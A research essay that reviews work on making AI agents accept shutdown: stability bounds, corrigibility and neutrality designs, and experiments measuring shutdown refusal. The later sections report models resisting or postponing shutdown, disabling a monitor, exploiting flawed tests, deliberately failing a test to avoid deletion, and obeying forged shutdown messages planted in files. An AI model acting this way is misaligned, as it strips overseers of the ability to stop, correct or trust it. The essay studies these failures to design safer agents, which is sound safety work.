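A guarantee also requires a value for $b$. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard. An upper bound is easy to compute by combining the constants of the separate layers. Gunter and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that one can efficiently compute the largest gradient from the specification of the network.

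They tried to keep this upper bound small by constraining the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained one. They had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$ to match the unconstrained model.

Suppose $b$ had values like these, ignoring differences in how the two papers measure size. The tighter bound would guarantee that the fast agent's shutdown probability falls by no more than 0.01 only if its embedding moved by at most 0.0002 when $b$ is 10, or $2 \times 10^{-267}$ when $b$ is $10^{264}$. No change to a prompt's wording is that small, since the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token.

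The real sensitivity is surely far lower. Newhouse and colleagues found that the largest activation in their $10^{264}$ model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. They conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise calls the product of the layers' constants a significantly loose bound, and describes a more practical estimate, the average size of the gradient over a sample of inputs.

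This kind of average suits the first-order formula because the formula weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Developers could record the gradient at every step of their sandbox runs and estimate how much an infinitesimal change in the inputs would matter.

For larger changes, the average can mislead. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved a model's internal activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another and recorded how the output changed. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed abruptly at a boundary. The regions between boundaries seemed to correspond to differences in meaning, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Gradients sampled inside a region are therefore close to zero and cannot be used to tell how near the boundary is. If a boundary separates test inputs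 from deployment inputs, which becomes more likely as models get better at telling them apart, a model could look very smooth in tests and still act differently once deployed.

The model's last step, softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities move by at most half as much as the scores, so softmax is not the source of the difficulty. For attention scores in GPT-2 and Qwen3, the largest measured factor was 0.4999, just under the limit of 0.5.

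However, many developers change this step when they deploy a model. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.1 before the conversion raises the factor from one half to 5. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so when "halt" and "continue" are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small movement can change the probability of "halt" from 1 to 0. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover agents that choose actions this way. Samplers that keep only the most likely tokens cause similar jumps whenever a token crosses the cut-off.

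Many current models also have discontinuities inside the network. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that state-of-the-art language models now widely use this design, and that it makes the output discontinuous. Near an input where the lowest-scoring selected expert ties with the highest-scoring unselected one, two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still go through different experts.

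Exact ties have zero volume in the space of inputs, so a given state almost certainly doesn't lie on one. The theorem can still hold for movements too small to reach the nearest tie, but no single $b$ works for larger movements. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input that drifts at random will almost surely reach a tie eventually, and that the first tie it reaches will involve just two experts. They also propose blending in the competing experts near a tie. This makes the output continuous with little extra computation, and it improved performance in their experiments on language and vision.

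Developers who have examples of deployment inputs don't need the derivative. The tighter bound requires only the total change in the token probabilities at each step, which developers can measure by running the model on a test input and its deployment counterpart and comparing the probabilities. The measurement includes the effect of any jumps in the network, so jumps don't invalidate the bound. But it covers only the inputs the developers compare, and even a difference of 0.002 at every token leaves no guarantee for an agent that works for 1,000 tokens.

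## Goals built to accept shutdown in any environment

The stability theorems assume that an agent already shuts down and that its environment changes only by a limited amount. Other researchers have tried to design agents that have no reason to resist shutdown, whatever environment they are in.

An early approach treats human interruptions as part of the agent's own policy. As Gunter and colleagues explain, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) and Langlois and Everitt (2021) study learning agents whose actions a human can override, for instance by shutting them down. Whether such an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action, even if a human then stops the agent from taking that next action. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action that actually comes next. SARSA therefore gives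 a low value to a corridor where operators often stop the agent, so the agent learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong recommend Q-learning or a modified version of SARSA.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) points out that this approach requires the states to leave out both the agent and the shutdown signals. If the states include OFF and a button that disables the signals, being off is just another low-value outcome, so even a Q-learning agent has a reason to press the button.

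### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson changes the agent's reward instead. The method treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and it concerns updates that arrive through channels the developers designated in advance. A goal is corrigible, in Hudson's sense, if the best actions would stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive all such updates. The construction has four steps:

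1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing any update that arrives during it.
2. Work out how much each action is worth under the original goal if the agent refuses.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only this immediate payment.

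If $a_0$ is an action combined with refusal and $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1],$$

where $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the value from step 2 and the last term adds $\delta$ only when the agent accepts.

Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but the agent can take a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the direct route takes four steps, the detour takes six, and the tile triggers a request half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the original goal and a bonus of 0.1, the choices have these values:

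| Route and response | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Detour, refuse | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Detour, accept | 5.90 | 6.00 |
| Direct, accept | 3.65 | 7.39 |

Because the agent can refuse a shutdown request without penalty, taking a detour to avoid shutdown only wastes time. A bonus then makes accepting slightly better than refusing. The agent gets this bonus for being willing to accept a request, not for receiving one, so it has no reason to provoke its own shutdown.

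Hudson's Theorem 3.1 states that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal does not value the agent having any particular goal for its own sake. It also states that, up to the first update request, the agent can expect to do as well by the original goal as an agent that still has that goal. This second result assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. If the environment does respond to the agent's goal, Hudson expects this to help the corrigible agent, because people will be more willing to cooperate with it.

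The qualifier "up to the first update request" matters because performance can differ afterward. In the example, both agents take the direct route and do equally well until they reach the tile. Over the whole run, the transformed agent averages 3.65 instead of 7.29 because half the time it stops, as the operators asked.

A shutdown request may also arrive halfway through an action. An agent whose reward depended on the action's result would have a reason to prevent this, but the transformed agent has already received its reward. Hudson proves that it has no incentive to avoid such interruptions. A further theorem shows that, when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that ignore the results of actions leave no such incentive.

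These theorems concern the agent's incentives, but an agent can block its own shutdown without having an incentive to. If a new wall lengthened the direct route from four steps to seven, the route past the button would be shorter. The agent would take it and disable the requests on its way, and its chance of being shut down would fall from one half to zero. Hudson acknowledges that ordinary actions may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises developers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always carries some penalty for the agent.

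The design could also fail if a designated shutdown channel breaks, because the transformation removes the incentive to block only designated channels. In one of Hudson's experiments, the intended behaviour was to disable an undesignated shutdown tile and leave the designated one working. If the designated channel failed and the operators tried to pull the power cable, the agent would have no reason to let them.

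In realistic environments nobody can calculate $Q_G$ exactly, so a second part of the network, called a critic, estimates it. Errors in the estimate don't affect whether the agent accepts or refuses shutdown on a given route, because both options use the same number, but they can affect which route it takes. In the example, the agent would take the detour if the critic overestimated its value by more than about 1.4.

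Hudson also extends the method to agents that build other agents by adding a large penalty for any action that creates an incorrigible agent. The proof assumes that the developers have a list of such actions.

In the experiment with two shutdown tiles, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models had information that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such a plan. They disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time when their goal was only to pass the tests, and 1 per cent of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still exploited the tests in 92 per cent of cases, so accepting shutdown did not make them better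 behaved in other ways. Hudson only described the goal to the models in this experiment and has not yet trained a language model on it.

### Five objectives in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which proved that no single reward function can do the job, gives the agent five separate objectives instead:

- **Deference:** the agent gets +1 for waiting for human approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
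- **Switch access:** it loses up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** it gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** it loses up to 1 for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible steps.
- **Task:** it gets the ordinary reward for its work, which must lie between $-B$ and $B$.

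The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation. If they are 30, 15, 10, 4 and 1, and $B$ is 1, acting without approval lowers the sum by 60 points, while truthfulness, caution and task reward together can raise it by at most 20 + 4 + 2 = 26.

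The main theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. This holds even if the human makes mistakes or has different information from the agent, but it depends on the limit $B$ on task reward. If deployment offered a task worth 100 and the human was about to refuse permission, the agent would get more reward by acting without approval. Developers therefore have to cap the task reward in every environment, including ones they haven't tested.

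A second theorem covers objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right),$$

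where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or taking an irreversible step. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the number of points by which deference, truthfulness and caution outweigh everything that could compete with them. With the weights above, they are 34, 14 and 2, if every irreversible step incurs the full caution penalty. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3 per cent.

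The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but this theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the learned sum is 40 points off in one history in a million and exact in all the others. The mean squared error is only 0.0016, but $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is 40 and the bound is far above 1. A history containing a shutdown request in an unfamiliar form could have such a large error. According to the paper, the remaining problem is the ordinary one of training data and generalisation.

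A third theorem extends the bound to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but its conditions are so strict that it covers hardly any agents. Every margin must be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights. The caution margin is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if

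$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}.$$

An agent with a discount factor of 1/9 gives little weight to rewards more than one step ahead. The theorem also multiplies the errors by $1 + 1/\gamma + 1/\gamma^2 + \dots$, with one term per round. With a discount factor of 0.05 and five rounds, this multiplier is 168,421. The design may still work over many rounds, but this proof does not show that it does for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

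Even if this approach works, the agent has to wait for approval before every action, which would make an office assistant slow. The guarantee also no longer holds if somebody tampers with the objectives. The paper proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, though it is possible to check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

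### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that do not care how long they run. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

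Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because outside simple test environments the agent never chooses a length outright. Any competent agent gives at least a small probability to being shut down at each possible time, whatever it does, and resisting only changes those probabilities.

Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if you are happy for a wheel to pick your ice cream flavour, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. A competent agent with no preference between lengths will therefore never give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

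His main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a second step much more likely:

| | Total if it stops after one step | Total if it stops after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

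An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 at the shorter length and 3 instead of 2 at the longer one. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists if, for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at one. He thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses resources that the agent could have put towards its goals.

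Often each option is better than the other at some lengths. For these cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's value at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose one action earns a user \$1 now and nothing later, while investing earns nothing now and \$3 at the second step. Over the two possible lengths, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This is sensible if the agent has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the second step. But it would also invest if the chance were 1 per cent, when investing would earn 3 cents on average and the other action would earn \$1.

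Hudson similarly objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. A commenter on an earlier essay by Thornley says that the agent must plan for bizarre situations, such as one where people saw it do something terrible but left it running. The commenter also thinks that deceiving people will often look like a good plan for some trajectory length, and that the agent will avoid shutdown as a side effect.

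Thornley discusses a change to the paperclip example that can undo the result. Suppose the agent thinks that surviving after resisting would show it is powerful, and that it would then make 10 paperclips in total instead of 2. Resisting is now better for the longer length, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. If each paperclip counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ requires resisting, which scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. The agent switches to resisting when the payoff from resisting at the longer length exceeds 4.

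Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of a second step by only 0.0001. This reply does not help if resisting has a direct benefit. An agent that needs memory might delete a monitoring program, for instance, and its attempt would not be feeble. Thornley's own example is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

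### Training neutral agents

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training agents to accept shutdown and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training carries over to gridworlds the agents have never seen. The agents collect coins of different values, and each gridworld has a button that delays shutdown.

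An agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives a reward of

$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer runs. The first factor makes a length less rewarding if the agent has chosen it more often than average.

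Suppose there are two run lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run twice. In the third run, collecting everything earns 0.9 if the agent chooses the long run again and 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Alternating would therefore earn more, but the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns at most 15.9, while one that chooses each length with equal probability can expect up to 32.7.

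Cullen and colleagues measure how random the choice of length is by its entropy:

$$\text{neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L = l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L = l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the run under policy $\pi$. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measure usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means within reach in a run of the chosen length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues had already proved that a policy that maximises the new reward also maximises both measures.

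The training set contained 976 gridworlds and the test set 200. None of the test layouts appeared in training, even rotated or reflected. Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared the new reward with an ordinary one that pays the value of each coin:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
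| PPO, new | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents trained on the new reward were more useful in the unfamiliar gridworlds, although less useful in the training ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training layouts too closely. The agents' neutrality was well short of 1. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time.

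Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task, then gave it the option to influence a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. Models trained on the ordinary reward did this 91 per cent of the time, and those trained on the new reward 47 per cent. This is weak evidence for the theory, which predicts that a neutral agent will never give anything up to influence its shutdown, because a model that had learned to choose at random would also influence the overseer about half the time.

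A later version of the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, includes a better test, in which two larger models were given prompts where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Learning to choose at random would not explain results this far below one half. But the Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than Neutrality. A probability of 0.30 is also still high, because an agent with five separate opportunities to influence shutdown would take at least one of them 83 per cent of the time.

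### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up the benefits of running longer. In his example, there are two coins to collect, and a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and uses the five steps to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between two steps and five. It counts as perfectly useful because it collects all it can in whatever time it has chosen, but on average it collects less than the ordinary agent.

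Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 2 in a two-step run or 6 in a five-step run. The ordinary agent gets 6, while the neutral agent, which chooses evenly between the two lengths, averages 4. If the longer run is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. Thorstad is right that the loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. But with two lengths and an even choice between them, the loss can never exceed half of the ordinary agent's reward.

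Cullen and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They agree that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But an agent could do well on that measure only by preferring longer runs, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that, outside gridworlds, a neutral agent would act like someone who is certain they cannot affect when they will die but can still work hard and invest for the future, rather than choosing at random how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether such agents are useful in the everyday sense.

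Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to a similar case, in which a car's owner refuses to pay for protection and comes back to a smashed windscreen. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a broken one. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But this does not answer Thorstad's main complaint, since the agent's users may well prefer the longer run.

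The property that keeps a neutral agent from resisting shutdown can also keep it from preventing a shutdown that nobody wants. Suppose an agent runs on a rented server and can give up one paperclip to renew the lease, which raises its chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.9. The numbers match those in Thornley's example of resisting shutdown, so a neutral agent lets the lease run out. Its owners would have to renew the lease themselves, or reward the agent for renewing it by an amount that does not depend on how long it then runs.

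## Tests of whether language models stop when the setting changes

The theorems limit how much an agent's shutdown behaviour can change when its environment changes by a known amount. The experiments below recorded changes in language models' shutdown behaviour, but none measured the change in environment using any of the theorems' distances, so they can't confirm or refute a theorem. They do give an idea of whether ordinary changes, such as a new kind of task or a reworded request, are small enough for a stability guarantee to cover.

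### Shutdown requests in recorded work

One way to test many settings efficiently is to cut off a recording of an agent at work, add a shutdown request and see what a model does next. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models and recordings from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and tried six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

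The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or reject it. It can first check a digital signature, which confirms that the request comes from the trusted operator. Under fixed rules, a reply counts as a refusal if the model postpones the shutdown, rejects it or keeps issuing commands for its task. The test blocks those commands, so it records the choice in one state, not whether the agent would ever have shut down.

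The overall refusal rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Refusals, per cent | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
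| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen refused about one in 110 requests on SWE-bench and one in nine on Terminal-Bench, so a developer who had tested it only on SWE-bench would have underestimated how often it refuses on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues warn that comparisons between SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and SWE-chat do not isolate the effect of the task, because the placement of the request, the reply format and the scoring rules also differ. On SWE-bench the request replaces the output of the agent's last command, on Terminal-Bench it follows that output, and on SWE-chat it arrives as the user's next message.

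The refusal rate also excludes replies that neither stop nor continue, such as empty or malformed ones, which make up 6.0 per cent of replies on Terminal-Bench. On that benchmark, Qwen registered a stop in only 73.9 per cent of trials and DeepSeek in 71.5 per cent, so an operator trying to stop either model would have failed more than a quarter of the time.

### Wording and position

Comparisons within one setting are easier to interpret because the tasks, interface and scoring stay the same. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen refused 27.5 per cent of shutdown requests that cited a production emergency and 2.3 per cent of those that said the task had been cancelled. Both messages ended with the same order to cease all activity and terminate immediately.

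This difference gives a rough idea of how much the model's output changed. The probability of any event changes by at most half the total change in the probabilities, by the inequality behind the tighter bound for fixed policies. A gap of 25 percentage points therefore requires the distribution over replies to change by at least 0.5 in total, out of a maximum of 2. That averages at least 0.005 per token over a reply of 100 tokens. The earlier example of a useful guarantee, for an agent that works for 1,000 tokens, allowed 0.0001 per token.

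The effect of the wording depends on the setting. On SWE-chat, Qwen refused 5.6 per cent of the emergency requests but 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop. On Terminal-Bench, it refused 3.5 per cent of plain requests. Some of the refusals of plain requests on SWE-chat look like mistakes about which command to use. Across all models, 46 per cent of them came from replies that accepted the order and then registered a postponement, without asking for more time.

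On Terminal-Bench, refusal rates also varied with position in the recording, and two models changed in opposite directions. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 21.6 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9 per cent in the last, mostly because it became less inclined to call the request suspicious. DeepSeek's rose from 1.0 to 8.7 per cent. Both changes were larger than the change in the average over all seven models, which fell from 4.0 to 1.9 per cent and would suggest a fairly stable response on its own.

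The models' stated reasons for refusing also varied. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of refusals described the request as suspicious and 22 per cent prioritised the task. Some replies treated an order to stop as a deadline. Kimi wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget" after being told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must terminate.

### Requests that the agent cannot verify

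Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests without the signature check, so the messages arrived as plain text with nothing to show who had sent them. They reported that removing the check raised the refusal rate on Terminal-Bench from 0 to 23.0 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen.

These pairs of figures overstate the effect of the check, because in the runs without it, every reply that doesn't register a stop counts as a refusal, even if it is empty or malformed. It is fairer to compare how often each model registered a stop. The last column of the table comes from another experiment, in which Biyani and colleagues hid a forged request in a file or database result that the model read during its task, so a model that stopped failed the test.

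| Terminal-Bench | Stops, with check | Stops, without check | Stops on 32 forged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 |

On this measure, Fable 5 still changes by 17 points on Terminal-Bench, instead of 23, but it hardly changes on SWE-bench, from 97.1 to 96.3 per cent. DeepSeek stopped much more often without the check, perhaps because the simpler protocol gave it fewer chances to format its answer wrongly.

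Models sometimes refuse a request to stop even after verifying its signature. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of refusals came after the model had run the check and received confirmation that the request was genuine. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen refused 1.8 per cent of the requests it had verified and 28.7 per cent of those it had not. Verification was optional, and a model that was going to ignore a request anyway may be less likely to verify it, so this difference doesn't show that forcing every model to verify would remove most refusals.

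The forged requests matter for the theory because the shutdown probability counts every stop as a success, even one the operator didn't request. By that measure Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed 26 of the 32 forgeries, is the safest model in the last column, even though anyone able to put a line of text in a file could switch it off. The definitions that require a response to the operator's request don't count these stops as successes.

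Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other, either obeying forged shutdown messages or ignoring genuine ones. Their more detailed results suggest that the trade is less strict. All the forgeries said, in the same words, that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. When the genuine message had the same wording but no signature, Fable 5 failed to stop only 4 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek and Kimi never failed in 50 trials each. These three models each obeyed between one and five of the 32 forgeries, so they told the two apart fairly well, presumably by where the message appeared. Fable 5 failed more often with other wordings, and did not stop after 70 per cent of the unsigned budget warnings.

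### Clearer instructions and the dispute over motives

An earlier and better-known experiment varied what models were told about shutdown before the request came. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had thirteen models solve maths problems, fetching each one by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

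Thorstad, who reviews the experiment, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

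Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the causes in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), using a similar environment and a stricter test. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its very next action was to run the command that would shut it down, so a model that first tried to save its answers failed. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
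|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. When the shutdown message came after the models had handed in their answers, all three complied every time, even under the original instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish their assigned task and were unsure which instruction mattered more. On this view, their behavior in this environment is little evidence of a drive to survive.

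Thorstad uses these results to argue that still clearer instructions would weaken the findings of Schlatter and colleagues. He also objects that they studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that the problem came mostly from one of the thirteen models. But the Google DeepMind team did not test that model, Grok 4. The team also tried the earlier experiment's clarified prompts in its own environment, and they worked less well than the team's new prompts. So instructions with nearly the same meaning can lead to different rates of compliance, and a developer can't tell from reading them which will work.

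In the comments on the post, one reader argues that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. A model that avoids shutdown because it sees that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task is reasoning just as the theory of shutdown avoidance predicts. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning for now without removing it. One of the investigators replies that a model may avoid shutdown because of the task in its prompt, or because it learned in training to preserve itself whatever its task. The first explanation fully accounts for the results, so they are no evidence for the second.

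The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about how much danger remains if the first explanation is right. The investigator thinks that a goal that comes from the prompt can be overruled in the prompt, and worries much more about goals that persist across contexts. The reader answers that a goal doesn't have to persist to be dangerous, because almost any task will give a new instance of the model the same reason to stay on.

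For the stability of shutdown, the reader's point seems to me the more important, because nearly every deployed agent has an unfinished task.

 An instruction that gives shutdown priority works only where somebody has included it, in a wording that the model follows.

### What the agent stands to lose

Later tests let researchers partly separate the two explanations. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated human leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept limits or hand its work to a replacement. The agent acts through simulated tools. Another model judges whether the agent shows self-preservation, which includes arguing, stalling, deceiving and blocking the outcome. Fixed rules check from the tool log whether the outcome happened.

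In SurvAIval, the models showed self-preservation in 26 per cent of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate in the signed ShutdownMod trials was much lower, at most 1.1 per cent. In ShutdownMod an operator orders the agent to stop, while in SurvAIval the human hands over the decision and then stays silent, so an obedient agent can still score badly by making poor decisions about its own shutdown.

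In twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. When every pressure towards self-preservation was set high, the agents' self-preservation prevented the desired outcome in 24 per cent of episodes. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode halved this to 12 per cent. The change lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's rate by 39 percentage points but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The share of all episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.

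Pairs of scenarios that differ only in who would be harmed give mixed evidence about why agents avoid shutdown. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. A wish to finish a task doesn't easily explain this difference. But agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 54 per cent of episodes when the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes, and in 10 per cent when it did not. Concern for the clinic accounts for most of the resistance when its notes were at risk.

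Scenarios like these may push models towards bad behaviour. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. It notes that one prominent study may have tested problem-solving more than a wish to survive, because the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action.

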